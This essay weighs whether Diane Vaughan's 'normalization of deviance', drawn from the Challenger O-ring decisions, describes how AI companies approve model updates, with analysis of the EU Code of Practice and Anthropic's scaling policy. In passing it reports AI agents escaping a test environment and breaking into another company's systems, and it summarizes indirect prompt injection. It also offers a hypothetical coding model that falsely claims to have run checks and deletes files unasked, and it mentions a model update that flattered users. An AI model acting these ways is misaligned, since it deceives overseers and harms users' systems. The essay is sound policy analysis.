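# Normalization of deviance and AI model updates: where the space shuttle analogy holds and where it fails

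## The O-ring decisions and the concept drawn from them

In the sociology of organizations, normalization of deviance is the process by which a group repeatedly reinterprets signs of danger as acceptable while following its own rules. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* to explain why NASA kept launching space shuttles for years even though their booster rockets came back with damaged seals. On 28 January 1986, the seals in one joint failed, and the shuttle Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

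Some writers on AI safety apply the term to companies that build large AI models. These companies release new versions often, sometimes within months of each other. According to the analogy, testers find an unwanted behavior in a version, the company decides the behavior is acceptable and releases the version, and no disaster follows, which makes the same behavior easier to accept next time. Does the process that preceded Challenger describe how AI companies approve new versions?

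Vaughan set out to document the story most people remember, in which NASA managers under pressure broke the safety rules, but she had to abandon it.

### The joint and its seals

Each shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters attached. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them from steel cases full of fuel, which workers stacked one on top of another. Where two cases met, the rim of one fitted into a slot in the rim of the other. Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to close the remaining gap, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The secondary O-ring was a backup in case the primary O-ring failed to seal.

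The designers' expectations matter more for the comparison with AI than the mechanics do. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, let alone burn them. So the original standard allowed no damage. Any damage was an anomaly, meaning an observed departure from what the engineers had designed, specified or predicted.

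An early anomaly appeared in a 1977 test, when engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol had predicted that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote memos objecting to the design, while Thiokol doubted that the result meant serious trouble. NASA used larger O-rings and thicker shims but did not redesign the joint. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The next flight still went ahead, and it had no O-ring anomaly.

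### Five steps and a precedent

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how she reconstructed the history of these decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She found the same five-step sequence, launch after launch. A flight from February 1984, known as 41-B, makes a good worked example, because the Commission's report covers every stage of it:

1. A signal of potential danger appears. Flight 41-B came back with erosion on two primary O-rings, one in each booster.
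2. An official act acknowledges the danger. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the damage in its own tracking system.
3. Engineers review the evidence. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch.
4. An official act accepts the risk. Marshall's entry for 8 March concluded that the problem was not a constraint on future launches. On 30 March, NASA's top-level review cleared the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur.
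5. The shuttle launches. Flight 41-C went up on 6 April and came home safely, with another eroded O-ring.

Taken by itself, this reasoning is defensible. Engineers recorded the damage, calculated a worst case, and had a test that covered it, though with only five thousandths of an inch to spare. The trouble came when they applied the same reasoning to later flights. Before 1981 they asked whether a returning booster's O-rings had any damage, but after March 1984 they asked whether the damage stayed within the calculated limit. An O-ring with moderate erosion failed the old standard and passed the new one, and each pass seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the joint.

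This is what Vaughan means by a precedent, an earlier acceptance that people use as the standard for the next decision. In her account, the first acceptance gave the engineers a numerical limit, and the successful mission that followed gave that limit its authority. Without the calculation, the engineers would probably have seen the safe return as luck. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared NASA's conduct to Russian roulette because NASA treated each safe flight as a reason to go ahead with the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers had an analysis as well as a run of good results, and the combination persuaded them.

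The standard kept moving. In January 1985 a flight came back with soot beyond the primary O-ring and heat marks on a secondary one, the backup, and the shuttles kept flying. Vaughan calls the series "an incremental descent into poor judgment", and stresses that every decision in it looked small and reasonable to the people who made it. To see the trend, someone had to look at the decisions in order, and no one at NASA had that job.

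### Three causes

Vaughan gives three causes to explain why the sequence kept repeating, and holds that none was enough on its own.

She calls how the belief formed the *production of culture*. By working through one damaged joint after another, managers and engineers came to share the conviction that the boosters were safe to fly. She was surprised that they did this together, contrary to the usual story of worried engineers opposing schedule-minded managers. The same engineers who argued against launching Challenger had produced the risk assessments that recommended flying in the years before.

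Vaughan calls the pressures that kept that belief in place the *culture of production*. NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would run like a bus service, flying often enough to cover much of its own cost. Money was short, and the launch rate became the measure of success. The engineers' training did little to counter this because, in Vaughan's description, the profession prepares people to expect tight budgets, compromise and hierarchy. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints. On the joints "we were just eroding O-rings", he said, whereas a booster with a bad parachute sank, which was expensive.

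The pace of the repair work is consistent with this account. In April 1984 NASA headquarters asked Marshall for a formal review of how the joints sealed. Thiokol sent a plan in May, and the final response came in August 1985. Going by the launch dates in the Commission's report, the shuttle flew eight times in between.

Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* to explain why nobody from outside the booster group stepped in. It means that division of labor and hierarchy hide the seriousness of a problem without anyone concealing it. NASA had an open and adversarial four-tiered review before each launch. At the lowest tier, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the same material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguities and contradictory data had dropped out. External safety regulators visited rarely and relied on NASA's engineers to tell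 them what was serious, so they did not hear about the O-rings if the engineers did not think they were a serious problem. Vaughan adds in *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization* that NASA's leaders had cut the resources and authority of the agency's internal safety organizations.

### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Experienced engineers looked at burnt seals and were not alarmed, partly because they saw the damage one event at a time rather than as a series of warnings leading up to an accident. Each event came in the middle of a lot of other work, on a vehicle that always came back with something wrong with it. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes three patterns that made the warnings easy to discount.

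A mixed signal is a warning that later good results contradict. A flight would come back with a damaged O-ring, and the engineers would find a cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint on the ring, and fix it. After several flights without O-ring damage, everyone would conclude that the fix had worked.

A weak signal is a warning that people think is unlikely to recur. The shuttle that flew in January 1985 had damage in several joints at once, after standing on the pad through three nights of about 19 to 20 °F. The engineers suspected the cold, but they had no data tying the damage to temperature, they knew of many other causes, and nobody expected Florida to have another cold spell like that. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who later fought hard against the Challenger launch, recalled that there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

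A routine signal is a warning so frequent that it seems ordinary. According to Vaughan, erosion occurred on every flight from mid-1985, although the Commission's flight-by-flight table lists no O-ring anomaly for a flight in October 1985. By mid-1985 NASA had adopted a new procedure to make sure that the O-rings sat in the right position, and the engineers knew that it made erosion more likely. When the erosion they had predicted occurred, they took it as proof that they understood the joint.

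Routine signals seem the most dangerous of the three patterns because more damage makes people more confident, whereas with mixed and weak signals they discount a warning.

### The eve of the launch

The night before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about the cold. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 °F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The Commission's table lists 31 °F at the joint the next morning, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives 36 °F at liftoff.

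The engineers were right, but their case was weak. They had divided up the charts to meet a deadline and had not reviewed them together. Some charts contained data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30 °F, and others showed trouble at 75 °F, which undercut the argument that cold was the problem. A few came from earlier presentations in which Thiokol had used the same data to recommend launching. Marshall's managers attacked the argument angrily. Thiokol went off the line to confer, four of its managers reversed the recommendation, and when Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. People at the other sites had thought the launch was about to be canceled, and the top Marshall decision maker had already started a list of people to call to stop it.

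Vaughan sees this as the old process repeated, with cold as the new anomaly. NASA's rule that every engineering recommendation needed hard numbers is sensible when someone wants to fly. That night the participants applied it to engineers who did not want to fly and who had little more than observation and a well-founded bad feeling. She thinks a hunch should have been enough to stop a launch.

The Presidential Commission called the launch decision flawed and found that those who made it did not know the recent history of O-ring problems or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. This seems to clash with Vaughan, who writes that everyone knew about the recurring damage and that the real question was how they defined the risk. The two claims probably concern different people. The booster group and its reviewers knew about the damage in detail, while top officials received only ten minutes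 and two pages of briefing.

### The people involved followed the rules

Vaughan began the research looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and Challenger seemed ideal because the Commission had identified a string of rule violations. She studied the three most controversial closely and, in the thirteenth month of the project, discovered that all three had complied with NASA's rules, so she abandoned her hypothesis of misconduct.

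The term "acceptable risk" misled outsiders because it sounded reckless. Feynman was astonished to find it on the engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan found it on the charts for other shuttle components as well, and later found the explanation in a 1981 NASA safety document. Because the shuttle was experimental, some hazards would remain even after the engineers had done everything they could. Before each launch, they had to analyze those remaining hazards and decide whether to fly with them. "Acceptable risk" was the formal label for a hazard that had been through this procedure.

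By late 1982, tests had persuaded Marshall's management that the secondary O-ring might stop working once the joint flexed under pressure. NASA therefore moved the joint into the category for parts without a reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's program rules required redundancy for such a system, so NASA approved a formal waiver, which an associate administrator signed on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight.

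In 1985, after a flight with extensive damage, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the booster project manager waived it before each later flight that preceded Challenger. The commissioners at the hearings were furious because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA triggered an extra review and that a waiver was the document signed and recorded at the end of it, so a waiver was evidence that people had followed the procedure.

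In her 1997 article, Vaughan states without qualification that NASA's managers followed every launch decision rule and the shuttle was lost anyway. The Commission, however, noted that nobody gave the 1981 erosion a tracking number, as was usual for flight anomalies. It also noted that the 1983 waiver bypassed the board that formally controlled program requirements, although representatives of the board signed it. The Commission saw a failure of management in all this, a reading that conflicts with Vaughan's.

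Vaughan sent her manuscript to the NASA and Thiokol people she had interviewed, and none of them contested her interpretation. This adds some support for it, but not a huge amount, since many of them had good reason to welcome a book that called the disaster a mistake instead of a crime. The one objection came from Boisjoly, who had no such reason and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

An AI company could follow its written release policy to the letter, document every exception and still normalize deviance, as NASA did. Secretly breaking that policy would be misconduct, which is different, although Vaughan thinks normalization can help explain how decent people come to commit it.

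The rule-following is also the part of the theory most easily lost in retelling. An otherwise careful Columbia Magazine article describes the concept as deviations from norms, "in this instance, safety protocols", becoming ingrained. That is close to the explanation Vaughan abandoned. The deviation at NASA was in the hardware, which did not perform as the engineers had predicted.

Lock and Bearman (2018), in *Normalization of deviation*, checked for such slips in 187 extracts from 118 published articles that cite Vaughan's book. They classed 24 of the extracts (12.8%) as inaccurate, and only 7 (3.7%) disagreed with her. The error rate is not terrible, but the low rate of disagreement seems more telling. Nearly everyone who cites the theory accepts it, but their agreement doesn't test it. So a writer on AI who points out how widely people accept normalization of deviance shows that the idea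 is popular, but gives little evidence that it holds in a new setting.

### What counts as a model update

On the AI side of the comparison, "a new version" can mean several quite different things.

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, developers run the model through an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers train it further to shape its behavior, for instance by giving it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly, or setting it tasks with checkable solutions. The model learns to follow instructions and refuse certain requests during this stage.

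Along with the weights, the company usually writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It may also add safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests and answers. Below, a model version means one released set of weights together with the instructions and safeguards that the company ships with it.

An update can change any of these parts:

- The company can continue post-training. It takes the weights of the current version and trains them further, so that the new version is a modified copy of the old one.
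- The company can start a new pretraining run from random weights, often with different data or a different size of model. This is retraining from scratch. The new version may share a name, a development team and much of the training recipe with the old one, but it does not inherit a single weight.
- The company can leave the weights alone and rewrite the instructions or adjust the safeguards. That takes very little time next to a training run, and it can still change how the model behaves.

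Some updates mix these approaches. For example, a company can redo the post-training from the beginning on an older pretrained model. The version number does not show which kind of update has happened, because companies choose the names. A small step in the number can accompany a large change in the weights, or the other way around.

The shuttle also changed over time. Between 1981 and 1986, NASA switched to a different putty, introduced a lighter motor case and raised the pressure used to check the joints for leaks. Still, every flight relied on the same basic joint, and NASA reused the boosters' steel cases after recovery. An engineer who compared the O-rings from one flight with those from the last was therefore comparing parts that had worked in the same or nearly the same conditions of design. Whether two versions of an AI model are as comparable depends heavily on the kind of update.

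### Vaughan's rules for comparing cases

Vaughan's method rests on analogy. She compares similar events in organizations that differ in size, complexity and purpose, on the grounds that all organizations share features such as hierarchy, division of labor, goals and conflict. She developed her theory by studying a drugstore chain that defrauded a state welfare department, then couples who were breaking up, then NASA. By that standard an AI company is a reasonable next case, since it resembles NASA more than a couple does.

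But the method has rules that a quick analogy can easily skip. The researcher has to explain the new case on its own terms before comparing it with the old one. When a researcher chooses a case because it looks like an example of a concept, Vaughan treats that choice as a hypothesis to be tested. The researcher should also collect enough detail to reveal differences between the cases, since a thin description will fit almost any theory. Those differences may disqualify the case, as Vaughan found when she chose Challenger as an example of misconduct and it turned out not to be one.

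In her 1997 article for people who fight forest fires, she uses the analogy modestly. She notes that NASA and the US Forest Service are both federal bureaucracies that depend on Congress for money, and that both do dangerous work under conditions that rules can't fully cover. The differences she names include that the people who decided to launch Challenger were never in physical danger and that their task involved no physical exertion. She then suggests things for the Forest Service to investigate, such as whether firefighters really have the "can-do" attitude that people attribute to them, without claiming that the agency is normalizing deviance.

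Vaughan applies the concept very widely, which is a further reason for caution. She suggests that it may fit agencies that overlook abuse in foster families, banks before the 2008 crisis, and even the loosening of Victorian attitudes to sex. She also writes that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change". If that is right, an AI company will almost certainly show some normalization, which by itself is not a sign of coming disaster, because people also get used to things that turn out to be harmless.

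The comparison therefore depends on two separate conclusions. The first is that the organization's standard for what is acceptable has shifted step by step, without anyone deciding that it should. The second is that, because of this shift, the organization is now running a risk it does not see. Both were true at NASA, but for an AI company either could be true without the other.

This suggests that a difference between rockets and language models matters only if it breaks a step that the conclusion depends on. Boosters burn fuel and models do not, but nothing in Vaughan's argument depends on fuel, so that difference can be set aside. Retraining from scratch may matter more, because the engineers' confidence rested on the assumption that the next joint would behave like the last one, and a new set of weights may badly weaken that assumption. Even then, the conclusion about the organization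 could still hold if the people who approve the new model use the earlier acceptance as their standard.

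## How accepting one AI release could set the standard for the next

NASA's engineers accepted O-ring erosion once, based on a calculation, and then used that decision as the standard for later flights. An AI company would do the same if it judged each new version by what it had accepted in the last one. Several writers say that something like this is already happening. They offer little direct evidence, but some of the rules governing AI releases would allow it.

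### Four mechanisms

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) develop the claim most fully in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They examine Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and the earlier literature on organizational failure, and argue that AI companies show all four at once.

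Production pressure pushes organizations to cut the friction that safety work causes, until the people who urge caution have to prove their case. Barkett and colleagues trace it to competition among a handful of AI developers and to rivalry between the United States and China. They claim that the burden of proof has already shifted, as it did at NASA. They cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2018 paper by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric of racing, and a 2025 paper by Felstead on collaboration between labs. Such works can give reasons to expect this shift, but showing that it has happened would require records of actual release decisions, and no AI company has published anything like the NASA archive that Vaughan studied.

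False assurance from prior success means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. It is the closest of the four to Vaughan's idea of a precedent. Barkett and colleagues describe a model that passes its evaluations and is deployed without incident, which people take as confirming both the model and the evaluations. They argue that each generation that does no visible damage makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard for the next. This matches NASA fairly well, where the calculated limit and the safe landings supported each other. But they cite only one source for the claim about successive generations, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani and colleagues. It was published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so it can't be evidence of how companies have approved releases since.

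The historical model for structural secrecy is Three Mile Island, where operators had become used to handling small anomalies informally, and information about them never reached anyone with the authority to act. At AI companies, the argument goes, safety teams, product teams and leadership see different information and have different incentives. The main evidence is public resignations by safety researchers, including Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 saying that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. His resignation doesn't fit Vaughan's term very well, because he was OpenAI's head of alignment and one of its executives, and he complained about the company's priorities, not about information failing to reach its leaders. It seems better evidence of production pressure.

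The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, nominally oversaw, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the evaluations and decide how to act on the results. This is probably the best supported of the four claims, since anyone can read the policies and see who applies them. However, "erosion" describes the AI case poorly, because AI companies have never had a regulator like the FAA, whose independence wore away over decades of cooperation.

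Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical and admit that they have no conclusive evidence. They write that the same facts also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions, and they propose a test on the revision histories of safety policies to distinguish such learning from normalization of deviance. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they note that the cases don't show how often these dynamics end in failure. They also concede that people in AI talk about such risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did. They argue that awareness doesn't help much while the organizational structure stays the same, but acknowledge that this is easier to assert than to verify.

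Their most recent example doesn't settle the matter either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical. The incident was dangerous, but it would count as normalization only if people at OpenAI had already seen milder versions of the behavior and accepted them, and Barkett and colleagues don't describe any such sequence.

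### Trusting output because it worked last time

In December 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes about the security of AI systems, compared AI with Challenger in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The post is about how much power companies give to a model's output, particularly in agents, which are systems that let a model take actions such as running code or sending messages.

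Rehberger starts from an ordinary rule of computer security, that a system has to check data from an untrusted source before acting on it. He argues that systems should treat a language model's output as untrusted, because models make mistakes and attackers can manipulate them. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it follows them. So a careful designer would put access checks and similar controls between the model and anything it could damage.

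Instead, he writes, companies increasingly let the output take effect directly. This usually goes well, and people lower their guard or drop human review "because it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. He points to agents that have formatted hard drives, opened random issues on the software site GitHub and wiped a production database. Chatbots have long carried notices that AI can make mistakes, but he notes that three years after ChatGPT's release, vendors were selling agents while telling customers that the agents might compromise their computers.

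One strength of this argument is its definite standard, "Treat model output as untrusted." The rule comes from an established discipline, and a reviewer can check whether a product follows it. But the drift Rehberger describes doesn't require a new model version. A company could keep the same weights for a year and give the model a little more access every month. Rehberger also infers the drift from finished products, so he can't tell whether the engineers skipped the analysis or did one and accepted the result, as NASA's engineers did.

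Many readers found the essay through the programmer Simon Willison, who linked to it on his blog. Willison (2025) describes normalization of deviance as what happens when organizations "get away with" ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards, and build that unsafe attitude into their culture. Relaxing standards is close to Vaughan's account, but ignoring protocols is close to the misconduct hypothesis that she abandoned. Embrace The Red makes a similar mistake when it describes the drift as happening through "temporary" shortcuts, since the people who accepted O-ring erosion went through a formal review each time.

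The two versions call for different remedies, because a compliance audit can catch companies that normalize danger by ignoring their protocols but not companies that do so while following them. On this point Barkett and colleagues are closer to Vaughan, and they conclude that adding more rules may not help much. When companies follow their protocols and still normalize danger, the contents of the rules matter more than compliance.

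### What AI companies have in writing

The shuttle's original standard allowed no O-ring damage, so a single burnt ring showed that something was wrong. AI companies also have many written standards, but few are strict enough for a single bad result to show a problem.

The closest equivalent is a behavior specification, a document in which a company sets out how it wants its model to act. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires one. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies.

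The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to tell the EU's AI Office which principles its model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and what standing instructions it receives. The list doesn't include how often the model may depart from these rules.

Every large language model sometimes departs from its specification. Developers know this before they release it, so one bad answer does not contradict anyone's understanding of how the model works. They still have to decide how many bad answers are too many. If the specification does not set a maximum rate, the people who approve the release have to find one elsewhere, and the rate they accepted for the previous version is an obvious candidate.

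Capability thresholds are a different kind of standard because they concern what a model can do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 2026 includes a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Crossing this threshold means that the company needs stronger safeguards, not that the model has malfunctioned, since developers expect models to become more capable. The counterpart to accepting O-ring damage would be accepting a safeguard that performed worse than the company had predicted.

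Two details of the policy seem well designed to prevent that kind of slide. Anthropic commits to keeping the programs that screen for weapons-related requests at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. Because the comparison is with the original safeguard, even the first of a series of small reductions would break the commitment. For a higher threshold, which concerns entirely new biological and chemical weapons, the test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could truthfully report that each release adds little to what people could already do with the previous one.

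Other parts of the policy are much looser. Anthropic says it can't yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low. Such an argument may well be better than a test nobody trusts, but NASA's engineers also had a reasonable argument for flying with eroded O-rings.

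The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, had a more mechanical rule. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds, or if they were above a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

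The EU Code is in between. Each company must define its own measurable tiers of risk, based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Once a model reaches the highest tier, the company must add another above it. This forces the company to look ahead, but it also means that the scale grows as its models become more capable. The company may release a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, but it may still release one that has reached a tier if it can justify its safeguards.

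Samwald and colleagues call this step "systemic risk acceptance determination", which resembles NASA's "acceptable risk" and is no more damning by itself. As a useful precaution, the Code also requires a company that justifies a release to write down the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and to revise its report to the AI Office if one of them occurs. This is close to recording the O-ring expectation in advance and giving a copy to an outside body. The company could still write a new justification, but the AI Office could compare it with the old one.

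A company can also take its standard from its competitors. Barkett and colleagues warn that when a technology has no mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as best. If all of those providers lowered their standards, what counts as best practice would fall too. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring "state of the art" methods in many places, which they define as going beyond best practice.

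### Approval by comparison

The Code has one provision under which an earlier model explicitly serves as the standard for a new one. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, separately for each type of risk. To do so it has to meet three conditions:

- After going through the process for identifying risks, the company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
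- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company doesn't know of any difference between the models, for instance in their design, tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has gone up.

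The benchmarks here measure capability, so a lower score counts as safer. The provision is therefore most useful for a smaller or cheaper model that follows a powerful one. A company couldn't honestly use it for a new flagship that is clearly more capable than any earlier model.

A model that qualifies is exempt from several outside checks. The company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers the free access that would otherwise be required afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report either. The company must still decide whether the risks are acceptable under its own tiers. Any drift would therefore appear first as a change in who examines the model, while the internal standard formally stayed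 in place.

A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full risk assessment and the report has been sent to the AI Office, or if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. In both cases the company must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The second route is the nearest thing in the Code to a precedent in Vaughan's sense, because a model can become the standard without ever having gone through the assessment. The rules needed some models to start from, but this route lets earlier release decisions substitute for an analysis.

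The Code is less clear about whether model C can qualify by comparison with model B if B itself qualified by comparison with model A. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the drafters write elsewhere of exempted "parts" of that assessment, which suggests that B has not completed it and so can't be a reference. But a company could reply that B completed everything the Code required of it, and no provision explicitly forbids such a chain of comparisons. If the AI Office allowed it, a company could disregard a minor increase between A and B, and then another between B and C.

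If model A loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference model for B or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The Boeing 737 shows what can go wrong with approval by comparison. When Airbus announced a more efficient competitor, Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, partly because regulators could then certify the plane as a variant of the existing one and airlines could avoid costly simulator training. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down in rare situations. During development, Boeing expanded the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Barkett and colleagues use the case mainly to illustrate weak oversight. It also illustrates the danger of reviewing only how a product differs from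 its predecessor, because reviewers then rely on the predecessor's good record for anything the comparison leaves out.

The choice of baseline also matters for the many changes companies make to a model between major releases. Under the Code, a company has to redo its assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include a material change in capabilities or tendencies through further post-training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss with a similar model. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to users.

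Whether this rule catches gradual drift depends on which version the company compares each update with. The sensible reading is that changes are measured from the last full report, so five small changes could together be material even if none is on its own. If a team compares each update only with the previous model, a series of small changes would never trigger the rule. The team might also misjudge which changes are small, as OpenAI did with a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

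Under a footnote to the industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy, a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This could save a lot of pointless paperwork, but it could also make the first approval the standard for every model later added to the category, unless the analysis states clearly which changes would put a model outside it.

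### Ten approvals

When each release is compared only with its predecessor, small increases in harm can compound. Suppose a company tests its models on a large set of risky requests, and the first version gives a harmful answer to 1% of them. The company allows each new version's rate to be up to a tenth higher than the previous version's. If every release uses the whole allowance, the rate after *n* more releases is 1% × 1.1ⁿ.

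| Release | Harm rate | Increase over previous version | Increase over first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1st update | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd update | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 5th update | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 8th update | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |
| 10th update | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

After ten approvals, the model gives harmful answers 2.59% of the time, up from 1% for the original. Every release passed the rule, but no one ever decided that 2.59% was acceptable. The same rule would have blocked a single release that raised the rate from 1% to 2.59%.

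Suppose the company sets a fixed ceiling of 1.5% instead. The fourth update passes at 1.46% and the fifth fails at 1.61%. The ceiling is loose enough to let the harm rate rise by half, but it still stops the fifth update because it limits the combined increase from all five.

A fixed reference point also makes the change much easier to measure. With 1,000 test requests, the company would expect about 10 harmful answers from the first version and 11 from the next, a difference that chance often produces. By the tenth update it would expect about 26, which is clearly more than 10. At the usual 5% significance level, testers would need roughly 163,000 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, but only about 1,100 per version to detect the difference between the first version and the tenth update. So a company that compares each version only with the one before it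 could honestly report "no significant change" ten times in a row.

NASA could not fly its 1981 shuttle mission again to see how the joints had looked at the start. An AI company has an advantage if it kept the weights of its first version, because with some computing time it can run both that version and the new one on today's tests.

The example shows steady drift because it assumes that every release raises the rate. If five updates raised the rate by a tenth and five lowered it by a tenth, the model would end up at about 0.95%, slightly better than it began. A permissive rule leads to drift only if something else keeps pushing the rate in the same direction. Production pressure could do that, for example if users dislike refusals and the company keeps making the model refuse less often. Finding out whether real harm rates follow such a path would take data from actual releases.

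Fixed standards also have problems. A test set from several years ago may miss new kinds of harm, and its questions may have appeared in the models' training data. A ceiling on the harm rate also doesn't account for growth in use, since 1% of a billion requests is a lot more harm than 1% of a million. Standards therefore need revision, and the chairs of the EU Code recommended a regular review, for instance every two years. A company can also weaken a standard when it revises it. But someone has to propose raising a ceiling from 1.5% to 3% and be named as responsible, whereas a baseline set by the last version changes with each release without anyone proposing it.

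Even a fixed numerical limit was not enough at NASA. After March 1984, the engineers had a limit on the depth of erosion, but it did not help them judge the soot and heat marks they found in January 1985.

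## Whether a new model version is a small step from the last one

Every shuttle flight used the same basic joint, but when an AI company retrains a model from scratch, nothing guarantees that the new model will behave like the old one.

One objection to the analogy is that normalization of deviance happens in small steps, each a little worse than the one before, while a model retrained from scratch may not be a small step from any earlier model. If it isn't, AI companies would not have NASA's problem, though they might have a different one, such as not knowing what they are releasing.

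The objection is right about the models, but it is less of a problem for the analogy, because the level of risk that people accept can also change step by step, separately from the booster or the model.

### Acceptance drifted more than the joint did

O-ring damage went up and down between flights, and some boosters came back with none. But the amount of damage people were willing to fly with kept increasing. Vaughan writes that managers and engineers "gradually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

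The habit of acceptance extended beyond the O-rings. NASA ranked each of the shuttle's 60,000 parts by what would happen if it failed, and more than 700 had the same rank as the boosters. "Catastrophe" was an official category, so when Boisjoly used the word in a 1985 memo, his readers at NASA saw a known classification, according to Vaughan, though the Commission later took it as a desperate warning. Managers and engineers who wanted to alarm each other talked about "a long day" or "a bad day".

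So words for danger lost their force across hundreds of parts, many of which can't have had much in common physically. The same can presumably happen across AI models. The shuttle evidence only partly supports this, because the numerical limit on erosion applied only to O-rings, and Vaughan doesn't show that accepting a flaw in one part made engineers accept a bigger flaw in another.

People's acceptance of flaws could still carry over from one model to an unrelated one. Suppose testers find that a coding model sometimes claims to have run checks that it never ran, and the company releases it with a warning. The next model, trained from scratch, doesn't do this, but it occasionally deletes files without asking. Someone argues that this is no worse than what the company shipped last time, and the people approving the release accept the new model by that standard.

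The objection does weaken the evidence behind such a decision. NASA's precedent included both people's willingness to fly and an analysis of the actual joint. A company can be just as willing to accept a flaw in a new set of weights, but most of its analysis of the old weights no longer applies. If it accepts the flaw because it accepted a similar one before, it therefore has a worse excuse than NASA had.

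The company may not do this, however. A team that treats the model as new will test it from the beginning and give little weight to the old decision. Whether teams behave this way is a factual question about organizations, and studying the design of neural networks can't settle it.

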